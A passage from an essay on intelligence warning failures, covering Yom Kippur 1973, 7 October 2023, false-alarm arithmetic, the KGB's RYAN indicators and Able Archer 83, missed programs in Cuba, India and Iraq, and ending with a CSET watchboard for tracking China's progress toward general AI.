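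Keeley relies mainly on the NSA's own histories, and almost all of the original reports are still secret, so outsiders can't check how confident the agency was at the time or whether it had been equally confident in May. But in the 1970s congressional investigators also mentioned the briefing. A British officer, Colonel John Davies, had reached the same conclusion from intercepted messages in the first days of October, but he could not persuade his colleagues either.

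The American failure depended partly on the Israeli one. Penney writes that American analysts assumed Israel would know if an attack was coming, and found it hard to contradict Israel about its own security. The two countries' agreement that there would be no war should therefore have counted for less than two independent opinions.

### Devil's advocates and 7 October 2023

Shryock remembered only one recommendation in the American post-mortem that directly addressed preconceptions, which was to find a systematic way to present the views of "devil's advocates." Israel went further when Ze'ira's successor, Shlomo Gazit, set up a Review Department inside military intelligence to argue against the service's own assessments. Since the mid-1980s the department's head has reported directly to the director of military intelligence, so that a branch chief cannot easily suppress its papers. Over time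 the department began to review how analysts worked as well as what they concluded.

It is hard to tell whether the new department improved the assessments. In November 1977, when Sadat flew to Israel to begin making peace, military intelligence still thought the visit might be part of a deception. This was the opposite error from 1973, and the department had not prevented it. Former officers still disagree about how much the department contributes. To settle this, someone would have to go through its papers and count how often it was right or wrong when it disagreed with the main assessment, and how often it changed anyone's mind.

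Early in 2023 Israel's director of military intelligence wrote, in the introduction to a book about his department, that it had substantially absorbed the lessons of Yom Kippur. On 7 October, fifty years and a day after the 1973 attack, thousands of fighters from Hamas, the Palestinian group that ruled the Gaza Strip, broke through the border fence. They and others killed about 1,200 people in Israel and took about 250 hostages.

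The Israeli army published summaries of its inquiries into the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, in February 2025. Its intelligence officers had believed for years that Hamas was deterred and mainly wanted to keep governing Gaza in relative calm. They had obtained a Hamas plan for a mass assault on the border, known in Israel as "Jericho Wall," but treated it as an aspiration that Hamas could not carry out. The Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, published its findings in March 2025 and admitted that it had made much the same mistake with the plan. During the night before the attack, officers noticed that dozens of phones in Gaza had switched to Israeli SIM cards, which had happened before without an attack. Senior commanders discussed that and other signs for hours, found an innocent explanation for each, and left the border lightly defended.

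As in 1973, the army's defense plan depended on warning. The army had also relied on a fence full of sensors and had not prepared for a surprise attack of anything like that size. In November 2025, a panel of retired officers led by Sami Turgeman reviewed the army's inquiries, judged several of them inadequate, and criticized the failure to draw conclusions from the captured plan. None of these bodies had the independence or legal powers of Agranat's commission, and the army and the Shin Bet were investigating themselves.

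The failure of 2023 was worse in one respect, because Israel already had the enemy's plan, which it had to infer from fragments in 1973. In July 2023 an analyst in Israel's signals intelligence unit pointed out that a Hamas training exercise closely matched the plan, *The New York Times* reported that November. A colonel praised her work but thought the scenario imaginary. The analyst had in effect used the plan as an indicator list and reported that the indicators were occurring.

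Israeli news media have also reported that the head of the Review Department warned several times in the weeks before the attack that Hamas might soon start a confrontation. If so, the department did what Gazit had created it to do, but its warnings made no difference. An official whose job is to disagree has trouble being believed because colleagues expect him to object, so they learn little from an objection about how worried he is. They would find it harder to dismiss a Gaza specialist who normally agrees with the assessment and suddenly breaks with it, but an organization cannot arrange that kind of dissent in advance.

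### Is surprise inevitable?

Five years after the 1973 war, the American political scientist Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that no reform can prevent intelligence failures. The evidence before a war is ambiguous, and analysts who are honest about that will hedge, which leaves decision-makers free to believe what they like. Reforms also tend to decay as the disaster that prompted them recedes into the past, and they create problems of their own. Analysts who always assume the worst will raise false alarms and use up money and patience, and a devil's advocate's objections may become a ritual. Betts expected only marginal improvement and advised governments to develop a "tolerance for disaster."

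The history of the Review Department closely fits his argument. Few countries have had stronger reasons than Israel to fix their warning systems, or have spent longer discussing a single failure. The spring 1973 alert also fits, because Elazar's cautious choice cost money and probably made caution harder to defend in October.

Grabo was more hopeful. She wrote her handbook because she thought the same analytical problems recur from crisis to crisis and analysts could learn from them. She believed surprise becomes less likely if people examine the physical evidence in detail and let it challenge their ideas about what the enemy would sensibly do. Some of the 1973 record supports her. The intelligence officers of the Israeli navy and of Northern Command, which faced Syria, lacked access to some of the most secret sources. They studied ships and troops instead, and concluded that Egypt and Syria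 were preparing for war. They seem to have done better partly because they saw less of the secret material on which the conception rested.

This evidence warrants the same caution as her praise of minority views. If those officers had also expected war in May, they had a lower threshold for alarm, but not necessarily a better method.

Uri Bar-Joseph, an Israeli political scientist and former intelligence analyst, puts much more weight on particular people. In *The Watchman Fell Asleep* (2005) and later work, he argues that a few officers, above all Ze'ira, kept warning from reaching the government. With the psychologist Arie Kruglanski, he attributes their conduct to a strong need for "cognitive closure," the wish to have a firm answer and keep it. The special means, the five analysts hidden behind paragraph 40, and the lieutenant's unsent papers are strong evidence for his argument. The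 commission also remarked on Ze'ira's self-confidence and his readiness to act as final arbiter. Ze'ira's predecessor, Aharon Yariv, was more willing to let subordinates argue, and the minority's view might have reached the cabinet under him.

But the commission also noted that Ze'ira had held his post for only a year and had inherited the conception from others. American analysts with different personalities reached the same conclusion, although they deferred to Israel, which weakens the comparison. The failure of 2023 is a more serious problem for Bar-Joseph because it happened under other people, in an organization that had spent decades teaching its officers not to behave like Ze'ira. The conduct of individuals probably explains why Israel had ten hours' notice in 1973 rather than several days, but it does not explain why intelligence services keep developing conceptions.

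Dahl's theory, introduced earlier with Pearl Harbor and Midway, is that success requires both precise intelligence and receptive leaders. Marwan's warning is good evidence that precision matters, because the government acted within hours of a message that named the day, after weeks of general indications had failed to move it. The 29 September report on Syria and the even more precise "Jericho Wall" show why the theory also needs receptive leaders. The Syria report specified the divisions, the width of the front and the orders already issued, but it did not change the American assessment.

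A theory with two requirements can explain any failure as the absence of one of them. To use it for prediction, one would have to measure how receptive a leader is before the crisis, independently of how he responds to the warning. Meir would be a difficult case because, although she was receptive on Saturday morning, she had received hardly any warnings before then that her intelligence chief endorsed.

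Betts and his critics disagree less than they seem to. Betts argues that some surprises will happen whatever governments do, which can be true even if each one was avoidable. Ze'ira could have switched on the listening devices, and the research division could have told ministers that most of its senior specialists expected war. Neither step required foresight, and either might have gained Israel a day or more. But no reform could guarantee that some other mistake would not cause the next failure.

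Davis concludes that the purpose of warning is to limit damage, and that a government that is well prepared but surprised may do better than one that is warned but unprepared. He compares it to a homeowner who cannot know when a burglar will come but can still install locks and an alarm. By this standard, the Israeli army's worst mistake in 1973 was having no proper plan for fighting without the reserves. It could have made one in any year before the war without knowing anything about Sadat's intentions.

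### The cases that nobody studied

Nearly all of this evidence comes from disasters, because inquiries such as Agranat's are set up after something has gone wrong. Shryock's office produced seven post-mortems between 1973 and 1975. He recalled that only one of its papers, which it did not classify as a post-mortem, dealt specifically with a success. No senior official had ever requested another of that kind.

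Investigating only failures makes some of their causes look more powerful than they are. Investigators who open the files after a surprise attack nearly always find a fixed belief and some reports that contradicted it. They would probably find the same in the files for an ordinary month, because analysts always work from beliefs and some reports always conflict with them. The conception led to correct forecasts in 1971, 1972 and the spring of 1973, but no commission investigated why. An inquiry into May 1973 might well have praised Ze'ira for staying calm.

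Successful warnings are also harder to find than failures. If Israel had mobilized on 1 October and Sadat had called off the attack, historians might now be discussing a second false alarm in one year. Dahl usefully compares failures with successes such as Midway and includes terrorist plots that the authorities stopped. But even his comparison leaves out cases in which leaders believed a precise warning that turned out to be wrong. Without those cases, nobody can tell how much a government should change its behavior in response to the next warning.

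## False alarms and the Soviet indicator list of the 1980s

Analysts who want to miss fewer attacks can warn on weaker evidence, but they will then raise more false alarms. In the example of the two neighboring states, the western analysts might warn whenever the eastern division draws live ammunition. They would miss few attacks, but they would also raise an alarm before every round of target practice. If they waited until the eastern army had also called up reservists, they would raise far fewer false alarms but would miss an attack by a division already at full strength. The amount of evidence they require before warning is their threshold. Changing the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other, and only better evidence reduces both.

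### Weekly reports and rare attacks

The American Watch Committee reported every week for about 25 years. Suppose a similar committee issues 1,300 weekly reports over the same period, and 8 of those weeks precede a real attack. If it warns of 80 percent of the attacks and raises a false alarm in 5 percent of the other 1,292 weeks, it will give about 6 true warnings and 65 false ones, so only about 9 percent of its warnings will be correct.

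The share is so low because quiet weeks outnumber dangerous ones by about 160 to 1, so even a small error rate produces many false alarms. An alarm is still informative, because it raises the chance that an attack is coming about fifteenfold from the 0.6 percent of an average week. But for half of the alarms to be real, the committee would have to cut its false alarms to about one week in 200 while still catching 80 percent of the attacks.

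The committee is right in about 95 percent of weeks, but a committee that never issued a warning would be right in more than 99 percent.

The next table shows what might happen if the committee kept the same evidence and changed only its threshold. All the rates are invented.

| Threshold | Attacks caught | Quiet weeks with a false alarm | True warnings | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
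| Low | 95% | 20% | 7.6 | 258 | 3% |
| Middle | 80% | 5% | 6.4 | 65 | 9% |
| High | 50% | 1% | 4.0 | 13 | 24% |

The committee would catch about one more attack in 25 years if it moved from the middle threshold to the low one, but it would also raise about 194 more false alarms. A government should accept that only if being ready for an attack prevents more than about 160 times the harm that a needless alert causes. This could be true for a fleet in harbor, but it probably isn't for a country that has to call up its reserves each time.

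### Crying wolf

The officials who receive the warnings see them one at a time. If each alarm has a 9 percent chance of being real, independently of the others, there is a 39 percent chance that the first ten an official receives are all false. At slightly under three alarms a year, ten alarms take about three and a half years, which is as long as many officials stay in one job. An official who saw only false alarms in that time could reasonably conclude that the committee's warnings are worthless.

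If officials disbelieve half of the alarms and act only on the rest, the government will respond to 3 of the 8 attacks instead of 6. At the low threshold, the committee catches nearly all of the attacks, but if officials are so tired of its alarms that they act on only one in five, they will respond to only one or two attacks. Past some point, analysts who warn more readily make surprise more likely. The Israeli alert of spring 1973 suggests that even one expensive alarm can have some of this effect.

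Grabo called the cry-wolf problem a real hazard, but she defended warning analysts against much of the blame. Many warnings that seem false, like those before May 1940, concern real plans that the attacker has postponed. Attackers wait for supplies, better weather or the result of mediation, and some delay because they think the date has leaked. Postponements make early warnings especially likely to look false, so a service that improves its collection and analysis may appear to become less reliable.

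She also called the idea that a warning analyst's job is to assume the worst "totally erroneous," because a service that always gave the most alarming interpretation really would be crying wolf. But she thought analysts should report an unlikely danger if it was grave enough. In her view, a judgment in early December 1941 that there was even a 10 percent chance that Japan would attack Pearl Harbor would probably have led commanders to disperse the fleet.

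Grabo's defense is fair to analysts who warned of real plans, but it is easy to abuse. Anyone whose warning has failed can claim that the enemy changed his mind, and readers cannot check this unless the enemy's records become public. Stating a probability would make the analyst more accountable. If a committee gives each alarm a 10 percent probability and about one in ten comes true, it has not misled anyone. Grabo reported that attempts to replace words like "probable" with percentages met considerable resistance because people did not want to sound precise in a confused situation.

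The calculations above treat a false alarm as a waste of money and patience. Grabo noted a worse possibility, that a government might respond to a warning with a large mobilization and provoke a preemptive strike. Between nuclear powers, a false alarm could therefore be as disastrous as a miss. This was a serious concern with the warning system the Soviet Union set up in the early 1980s.

### Operation RYAN

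In May 1981 the KGB, the Soviet security and foreign intelligence service, held a conference of its senior officers in Moscow. Its chairman, Yuri Andropov, and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, told them that the United States was actively preparing for nuclear war. The KGB would now search for signs of a surprise attack under the name RYAN, a Russian acronym for "nuclear missile attack." In *Forecasting Nuclear War*, Schaefer, Jones and Fischer trace the planning to 1979. They write that the conference also covered many other possible surprises, and that one KGB officer's list of the service's new concerns included morale and the construction industry.

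Soviet leaders were especially worried about the American Pershing II missiles due to arrive in West Germany at the end of 1983. These missiles could reach their targets so quickly that they might kill the leadership before it could order retaliation.

For years, outsiders knew about RYAN mainly from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British. In 1991 he and the historian Christopher Andrew published a telegram of February 1983 that gave the London office seven immediate tasks and thirteen longer-term ones. Officers were to find possible evacuation sites, estimate how much blood the blood banks held, and watch the heads of churches and banks. The book reproduced only the first page of the Russian original, so readers had to trust the translation of the rest. Documents published later by the National Security Archive (2018), a research group in Washington,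 support his account. They include Andropov's speeches of 1981 and evidence that worry about war had reached the Politburo and the General Staff by autumn 1983.

The fullest surviving list is the KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984), which it sent to its East German allies. The KGB sorted the signs into political, military, intelligence, civil defense and economic areas, and within each area went from broad tasks to "special indicators" that someone could observe. The entries include an unusual number of official cars parked at the White House, former presidents arriving in Washington, several officials leaving a reception at the same time, mass campaigns for blood donors, the closing of the largest museums, and the mass slaughter of livestock to store the meat.

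A few entries would have been almost conclusive, such as a request to use nuclear weapons arriving at NATO headquarters, but a spy who could report that would hardly need the rest of the list. The entries that were easy to observe were much weaker evidence. A White House parking lot may fill up because of a budget dispute or a coup in a distant country, so a full lot is only slightly more likely if the president is planning a nuclear attack. Another entry describes troops kept at increased readiness "under the pretext to conduct exercises," which looks the same as a real exercise to an outside observer.

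Fischer, a retired CIA officer, argues in *Forecasting Nuclear War* that the approach suited an earlier age, when countries needed weeks to mobilize. He thinks the KGB based some indicators, such as the slaughter of cattle, on what the Warsaw Pact itself would do. Jones, writing in the same collection, thinks the full list makes RYAN look more rational than Gordievsky's shorter version did. For instance, the watchers had identified the two aircraft from which an American president would command a nuclear war.

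The KGB knew about the problem Fischer describes. *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984) records a meeting in East Berlin between Lev Shapkin, a deputy head of KGB foreign intelligence, and Markus Wolf, who ran the foreign intelligence branch of the Stasi, the East German security ministry. Shapkin said that about a third of the enemy's nuclear forces were always at high readiness, so the Americans could decide on a surprise attack without taking all the steps on the list. He wanted the list to include only steps that an attacker could not do without, which is much like Patton's test for an indicator. Blood drives and museum closures, which were on the list, do not seem to meet this test. Shapkin also worried about being deceived by the large number of signs.

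### The East German list

The East German minister ordered his whole service to join the search in February 1985. The Stasi's *Report on Development and Achieved State of Work Regarding Early Recognition* (1986) counted 292 indicators in the catalogue and claimed that its officers could cover 226 of them, or 77 percent, "though to varying degree." The most serious gaps were in coverage of the political and military leadership, which needed more work, and of American strategic nuclear forces, which the Stasi had no reliable way to monitor. The Stasi had not yet worked out which indicators deserved the most weight and was still collecting as many as possible.

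The additions proposed in April 1986 show how an indicator list can stop distinguishing war from peace. In the section on intelligence services, the Stasi wanted officers to report when Western agencies increased all kinds of activity, and also when Western intelligence officers working abroad under official cover reduced or stopped theirs. Officers were also to report efforts by Western services to keep to their usual routine when other events should have made them busier.

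Watching for changes in both directions makes some sense, because an army about to attack might send out more patrols or suddenly call them all in. But if an increase and a decrease both make an attack more likely, then normal activity has to make it less likely, or the analyst will become more worried whatever he sees. The item about unchanged routine was not strictly contradictory, since it applied only when analysts expected an increase, but in practice it gave a worried officer something to report in almost any month.

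The Soviet authorities also tried to use a computer. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) describes a model with 40,000 weighted military, political and economic factors, including indicators that agents reported from abroad. By 1984 it put Soviet power at 45 percent of American power. Even if that figure was right, it measured relative strength, and it implied danger only to people who already believed that the United States would attack once it was strong enough. The description probably comes from Gordievsky, so outsiders cannot tell how much influence the model had. Wolf's branch of the Stasi already had computer applications in 1984, but in 1986 it still had to draw up a plan for using computers to look for signs of an attack.

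### How asking for signs produces reports of them

Gordievsky described RYAN as "a vicious circle of intelligence collection and assessment." Officers abroad had to report alarming information even if they doubted it. Their reports then alarmed headquarters, which demanded more.

This can happen even if every report is true. Suppose the windows of a defense ministry are lit late on one working evening in five, and a KGB officer walks past once a month. He sees the lights two or three times a year and attaches no importance to them. Then headquarters tells him to check every working evening and report any late work. He will now send about 48 reports a year, although the ministry's habits have not changed. If he does not also report the evenings when the windows were dark, headquarters may easily think that activity has increased.

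A long list has a similar effect. Suppose officers can observe 226 indicators, each with a 3 percent chance of appearing in any month for an innocent reason. They will report about seven a month even in complete peace. If the indicators are independent, officers will have a month with nothing to report about once every eighty years.

Some of the signs may have been reactions to the search itself. The KGB list included closer surveillance of Soviet employees and new restrictions on their travel. According to Jones and colleagues, the FBI noticed from 1982 that Soviet officers were trying harder to get American military plans. A counterintelligence service that notices this will probably follow those officers more closely, and the officers can then report the closer surveillance.

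The Communist services understood parts of this problem. The Stasi called it a proven axiom that analysts can assess unusual events only if they continuously monitor the normal situation, and it set up a round-the-clock situation room to do this. According to Wolf, the KGB gave field units assignments based on the indicator list but did not show them the list itself, partly for secrecy and partly to avoid "boilerplate language." Presumably, officers who had the list would have copied its wording into their reports. But the KGB also required selected officers abroad to report on RYAN every month, even if they had nothing to report.

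Vadim Bakatin, the last chairman of the KGB, remembered the system differently. Fischer quotes him as calling it window dressing that amounted to regular reports that no country meant to drop nuclear bombs in the next few days. If most reports were like that, they can't have frightened headquarters much. The surviving monthly summaries, which begin in August 1986, suggest routine more than panic. The KGB's *About Results of Intelligence Activities to Note Indicators* (1986), for example, lists NATO governments' consultations after the Reykjavik summit among the signs of a possible attack, although allies would naturally discuss a summit. The reports continued until at least April 1989. There is no comparable series for the tense year of 1983, and the claim that officers sent in alarms they did not believe still depends heavily on Gordievsky.

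### Able Archer 83

Able Archer was an annual exercise in which NATO headquarters practiced the procedures for using nuclear weapons. The 1983 exercise took place in early November, two months after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner and shortly before the Pershing missiles were due to arrive. It followed larger maneuvers for which 170 flights had brought 19,000 American soldiers to Europe under radio silence. Headquarters staff tried out new release procedures and moved to an alternate war headquarters, and some aircraft taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads. According to Gordievsky, Moscow told KGB offices in Western Europe on 8 or 9 November that American bases had gone on alert, which was untrue, and implied that the countdown to a nuclear attack might have begun.

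In February 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers with access to secret files, concluded that the United States might have put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger" in 1983. The board had studied hundreds of documents and interviewed more than 75 people, and it had little doubt that Soviet leaders were genuinely worried. Around the time of NATO's Able Archer exercise that November, Soviet forces flew more than 36 intelligence missions and moved nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage to the units that would use them. They also suspended all other flights from 4 to 10 November, probably to have as many aircraft as possible ready for combat.

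American analysts had judged the same events differently. Two national estimates in 1984 stated that Soviet leaders did not perceive a genuine danger of imminent war, and treated their talk of such a danger as propaganda. According to the *Editorial Note* on the exercise in the State Department's documentary series on foreign relations, the analysts reasoned that Moscow would have alerted more than selected air units if it had feared an attack. The board thought the analysts had been far too certain, though it admitted having information they had lacked. The series describes the Soviet motives as still unclear.

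The historian Simon Miles used Communist records to argue in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) that RYAN was nowhere near operational in November 1983 and that Warsaw Pact observers watched Able Archer calmly. The East German files support him on RYAN. In a Stasi record dated 7 November 1983, a deputy chairman of the KGB says that no central decisions about it had yet been made, and the KGB's special RYAN division dates from July 1984. Fischer adds that the leaders were less frightened in private than in public. In 1981 Andropov told the East German minister that the Americans were preparing for war but were not willing to start one, though he said he might be wrong. In May 1983 the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told the Politburo that the Americans would not dare to use nuclear missiles without sufficient reason.

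The skeptics are probably right that RYAN did not bring the world close to war that November. Most of the board's evidence concerns the Soviet air force, which had its own sources and did not rely on the KGB's counts of parked cars. But the air force's reaction is well documented, and the argument that a partial alert proves there was no fear is weak, because a commander who saw a 2 percent chance that the exercise was cover for an attack might sensibly arm some of his aircraft without alerting the rest of the army.

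The danger depended partly on NATO's response. On 5 November Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, read that Soviet fighter-bomber units in East Germany had gone on heightened alert. One squadron in each regiment was to be armed and ready to take off within 30 minutes. His commander asked whether American forces should raise their own alert, and Perroots advised him to wait. If they had raised it, Soviet observers would have seen real preparations where there had been only simulated ones, which would have seemed to confirm the false alarm. The board praised his decision but noted that he had made it on instinct, without guidance.

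Perroots later learned from another intercepted report that a Soviet air army in Poland had prepared for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. He wrote in 1989 that he was not sure what he would have advised if he had known this at the time. He was also troubled that the American warning system had missed the suspension of Soviet flights for a week. Each quiet day had an innocent explanation, such as the 7 November holiday for the anniversary of the Russian Revolution. He suggested holding the exercise at another time of year.

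## Warning of a program instead of an attack

The Able Archer exercise ended on schedule in November 1983, and after that nobody could still think it was cover for an attack. Warning analysts usually learn within weeks or months whether a feared attack is coming, but someone watching for a hidden program might still not know after ten years whether it exists.

### How a program differs from an attack

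Suppose the eastern state in the earlier example has signed a treaty against making nerve gas, and the western analysts suspect it of cheating. Nerve gases are chemically similar to some insecticides, so a factory that makes one has much of the equipment needed to make the other.

When the analysts watched for an attack, they knew the division's barracks, strength and habits, but they have nothing comparable to count when they monitor the treaty. The forbidden work might be going on at a pesticide plant they already watch, or in a building they have never heard of. If it is at the plant, they will see the same workers arriving and tankers leaving as if the plant made only insecticide. As long as the plant operates and the state never uses the gas, the analysts will be unable to tell from outside whether their suspicion is correct.

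The deadline is also different. Warning of an attack has to come before the attack, but warning of a program is strategic if the other parties can still do something about it, such as demand an inspection, which may be true in the third month or the thirtieth. A spy's report that arrives six months late is useless as warning of an attack but may be excellent evidence of a program.

Cold War indicator lists are a poor starting point for warning of a program, because their compilers removed very slow preparations. Grabo gave the example of a decision to start building large numbers of submarines, whose relevance to a war at some future date was "questionable, at best." But under a treaty that limited submarines, building them would itself be the violation. A program consists mostly of slow steps like this: hiring people, putting up buildings, buying equipment and testing what the program produces.

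Grabo also called an indicator list "a sometime thing" that might be useful twice in a decade, when a real crisis came. An office looking for hidden programs would need its list in the quiet years too, because a program can continue through all of them. She described Berlin and Southeast Asia as almost chronic warning problems, but even there analysts were mostly waiting for a sudden move.

The long duration of a program also gives watchers more chances to detect it. Employees quit, suppliers talk, and a building that went unnoticed in the first year may be hard to overlook by the third. Whether these extra chances make up for having no attack date or known army to watch depends on the case. Four well-known failures of American intelligence involved cases ranging from something close to an attack to a program that did not exist.

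### Berlin, August 1961

On the night of 12 August 1961, East German police and soldiers began stringing barbed wire along the border between East and West Berlin, and by morning they had closed it. The open border had been the last easy way out of East Germany. About 30,000 people had left in July alone.

Several signs were visible beforehand. The East German government clearly could not let such losses continue. The Warsaw Pact leaders had met in Moscow at the beginning of August, and on the 10th Ivan Konev, a famous wartime marshal, appeared as the new commander of Soviet forces in Germany. Senator William Fulbright had already wondered on American television on 30 July why the East Germans had not closed the border.

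Western governments were mainly preparing for a move against the roads and air corridors to West Berlin, because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had threatened to hand control of them to East Germany. But East Germany was trying to stop its own people from leaving.

Good collection also gave the analysts false confidence. Berlin was full of Western agents, and refugees brought fresh news every day, so analysts reasonably expected a large operation to leak and took the lack of a report as a sign that none was coming. But only a small group of East German officials knew the whole plan. The police and troops they needed were already nearby, and barbed wire is a normal thing for an army to have.

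This case closely resembles an attack. Known forces carried out the operation on a fixed date after weeks of preparation, and the uncertainty ended on Sunday morning.

### Cuba, 1962

In the summer of 1962, the Soviet Union sent nuclear missiles and at least 20,000 combat troops to Cuba. The West did not hear even a rumor of the troops' departure. Soviet records later showed that the whole force numbered more than 40,000. The planners named the operation Anadyr, after a river in the far northeast of Siberia, and issued some units winter clothing so that the soldiers would think they were going north.

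The signs appeared in Cuba. Soviet shipping to the island rose sharply from July, and on 29 August an American U-2 reconnaissance aircraft photographed sites for anti-aircraft missiles. Both fitted Moscow's claim that it was giving an ally weapons to defend itself. A national intelligence estimate of 19 September acknowledged that the Soviet Union could gain from putting nuclear missiles in Cuba, but judged that doing so would be out of keeping with Soviet practice.

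American analysts also had reports of missiles in Cuba, but they had been receiving them for years. Richard Lehman, who reviewed the CIA's performance that November, counted 211 reports of missile activity from before 1962, and every one was false or mistaken. Another Cuban refugee's claim to have seen a missile was therefore weak evidence. A few reports in September were better because they were specific. They described unusually long trailers on the roads and a closed area near San Cristóbal, in western Cuba. These details helped direct the U-2 that photographed the missile sites on 14 October. US officials had been restricting flights over Cuba since early September because they were afraid of losing an aircraft.

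*U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* (Best, 1998) lists Cuba among the surprises that happened partly because analysts could not imagine a hostile government doing something that looked illogical. Best quotes Sherman Kent, who was responsible for the September estimate, as writing that man often blinds himself "by going for the comforting hypothesis." Kent was probably too hard on himself, since there had already been 211 false reports and the Soviet government had never stationed such missiles so far from home.

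The deployment took about three months, so the Americans still had time to discover it after missing the departure and most of the arrivals. They photographed the missiles before all of them were ready, and Kennedy had almost a week to decide what to do before he announced the discovery. The evidence was also unusually clear, because nobody could explain a good picture of a medium-range missile on its trailer as air defense.

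### India, 1998

India exploded its first nuclear device in 1974 and did not test again for 24 years. According to the National Security Archive, India came close to testing several times but pulled back. In late 1995, American intelligence saw test preparations at Pokharan, the desert test site. The US government protested, and many observers believe this persuaded India to stop.

In March 1998 a coalition led by the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) came to power in India. The party's manifesto had promised to "exercise the option to induct nuclear weapons." When American officials raised concerns in April, Indian leaders said they were reviewing national security policy and were unlikely to do anything hasty. India began testing nuclear weapons on 11 May, and the American agencies had given no warning.

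The director of central intelligence gave David Jeremiah, a retired admiral, ten days to find out why. His full report is secret, but he discussed its main conclusions in public. He thought analysts and policymakers had assumed the BJP would behave like a Western party, which might moderate its promises once it was in office and saw what sanctions would cost. He also found that the agencies had coordinated their collection poorly and had far more photographs than people to study them; one analyst was regularly assigned to the problem.

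India had meanwhile learned what to hide, probably because the protest of 1995 showed its officials which signs the Americans had noticed. Clark (2021) describes how crews at Pokharan worked at night and returned their heavy equipment to its old parking spots by dawn. They covered the shafts with netting and the cables with sand and plants. Scientists traveled in small groups under false names, supposedly on their way to conferences, and workers used code words on the radio, such as "White House" for one shaft.

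Jeremiah's team put ten analysts on the evidence for about five days and, in hindsight, could piece together signs that something might have been going on. But he pointed out that much of the same activity had been visible at Pokharan for years, so an analyst would have had to notice that it was unusual in the last few days. Any long-running program poses this problem. An indicator list is supposed to catch changes from routine, but a state that keeps a site permanently half-prepared makes preparation part of the routine.

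In this case, the analysts had followed the program since before the 1974 test. They missed an event within it, much as they might miss an attack by an army they had counted correctly. Best notes that the agencies scrutinized the site regularly but not constantly, which was enough to follow a program over the years but not to catch what happened in its last week.

The protest of 1995 also shows how acting on a warning may make the next one harder. Jeremiah believed that the protest had probably averted a test, which is the best result a warning can have, but it also made the same indicators less useful the next time. An attacker might never need to hide the same attack twice, but a state running a program can learn from each accusation and carry on.

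### Iraq, 2002

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies stated in a national estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, which had more than a thousand people, then searched the country and questioned its scientists. It reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stocks and ended its nuclear program in 1991, and had abandoned its biological program by the mid-1990s. Saddam Hussein had apparently hoped to resume some of this work after sanctions ended.

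The analysts had real indications, but each indication also had an innocent explanation. Iraq was buying high-strength aluminum tubes. CIA analysts thought the tubes were for centrifuges to enrich uranium, while specialists at the Department of Energy thought, correctly, that they were more likely to be for artillery rockets. Satellites photographed a type of tanker truck at suspected chemical sites. Analysts associated these trucks with moving chemical weapons, though the trucks could equally carry water. An Iraqi exile in Germany described mobile laboratories for making germs. He had made up the story, and the CIA did not interview him until 2004.

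An official commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reported on the failure in 2005. It found that activity at the chemical sites may have appeared to increase only because American satellites had begun photographing them more often. The KGB's demand for reports on lighted windows could have misled Moscow in the same way.

An earlier mistake made this one more likely. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the same agencies had badly underestimated Iraq's nuclear program, which inspectors uncovered only after the war. Iraq then lied to the inspectors for years and secretly destroyed many of its weapons without keeping records that could prove it. By 2002 an analyst who found little evidence of weapons could easily conclude that Iraq was hiding them well, because it had done so before.

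A false warning of an attack is exposed when the attack does not come. The false warning about Iraq's weapons could have lasted indefinitely because it did not predict an event by a certain date. United Nations inspectors returned in November 2002 and visited hundreds of sites without finding stockpiles or a revived nuclear program, but many people who believed in the weapons took this as more proof of concealment. They were proved wrong only after an invasion, and no government can plan to invade a country to check its estimates.

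### How much silence proves

In 1961, analysts working on Berlin gave too much weight to the absence of evidence because they had confidence in their sources. Analysts working on Iraq in 2002 made the opposite mistake and gave it almost no weight.

If reports are at least as likely when a program exists as when it doesn't, then by Bayes' rule a month without reports cannot make a program more likely. It leaves the estimate unchanged if reports are equally likely either way, as they were in 1973 when Israel's listening devices were switched off. An analyst may therefore say that the lack of reports about Iraq proves little, but not that it is evidence of a program.

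The opposite error is more serious with programs because the silence can last so long. Suppose the western analysts put the chance of a secret nerve gas program at 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9. They think they would have a 10 percent chance of detecting a real program in any month and would never report one falsely. After two years, a real program would have only an 8 percent chance of having stayed hidden (0.9 to the 24th power). If there has been no report by then, the odds that the program exists fall to 0.08 to 9, a probability of less than 1 percent.

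That calculation treats each month as an independent chance to detect the program. But if the collectors cannot see the program in January because they have no source near it, they probably can't see it in February either. Suppose instead there is an even chance that they have no access at all, and an even chance that they have good access and would detect the program 20 percent of the time each month. The average chance of detection in the first month is still 10 percent. After two years, however, a real program would have a slightly better than even chance of still being hidden. The odds that the program exists fall only to about 0.5 to 9, a probability of about 5 percent, and ten more years of silence would leave them there.

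The extra time analysts have to detect a program is therefore less useful than it seems, unless they use it to find new ways of looking for one. An analyst who has heard nothing for a decade should ask what would have produced a report and whether anyone has ever tested it.

### A watchboard for general AI in China

Two research groups have already applied the language of indications and warning to AI. In *China's Advanced AI Research*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022) at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) described a pilot "watchboard" for following China's progress toward general AI. By general AI they meant broadly capable software that can function autonomously in unfamiliar situations, whether or not it resembles human intelligence. They built the watchboard partly because they saw little chance that China would allow direct safety inspections.

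Hannas and colleagues began with a database of people, institutions and research, taken from open sources, mostly in Chinese. It covered conventional machine learning, AI modeled on the brain, and devices that connect brains to computers. They then listed 31 general indicators, 20 research topics, and a set of keywords in Chinese and English. Software would search journals, news and the internet for the keywords and send alerts to analysts. They found no ready-made indicators for general AI like those for weapons of mass destruction, because nobody agreed on the goal and there were no precedents.

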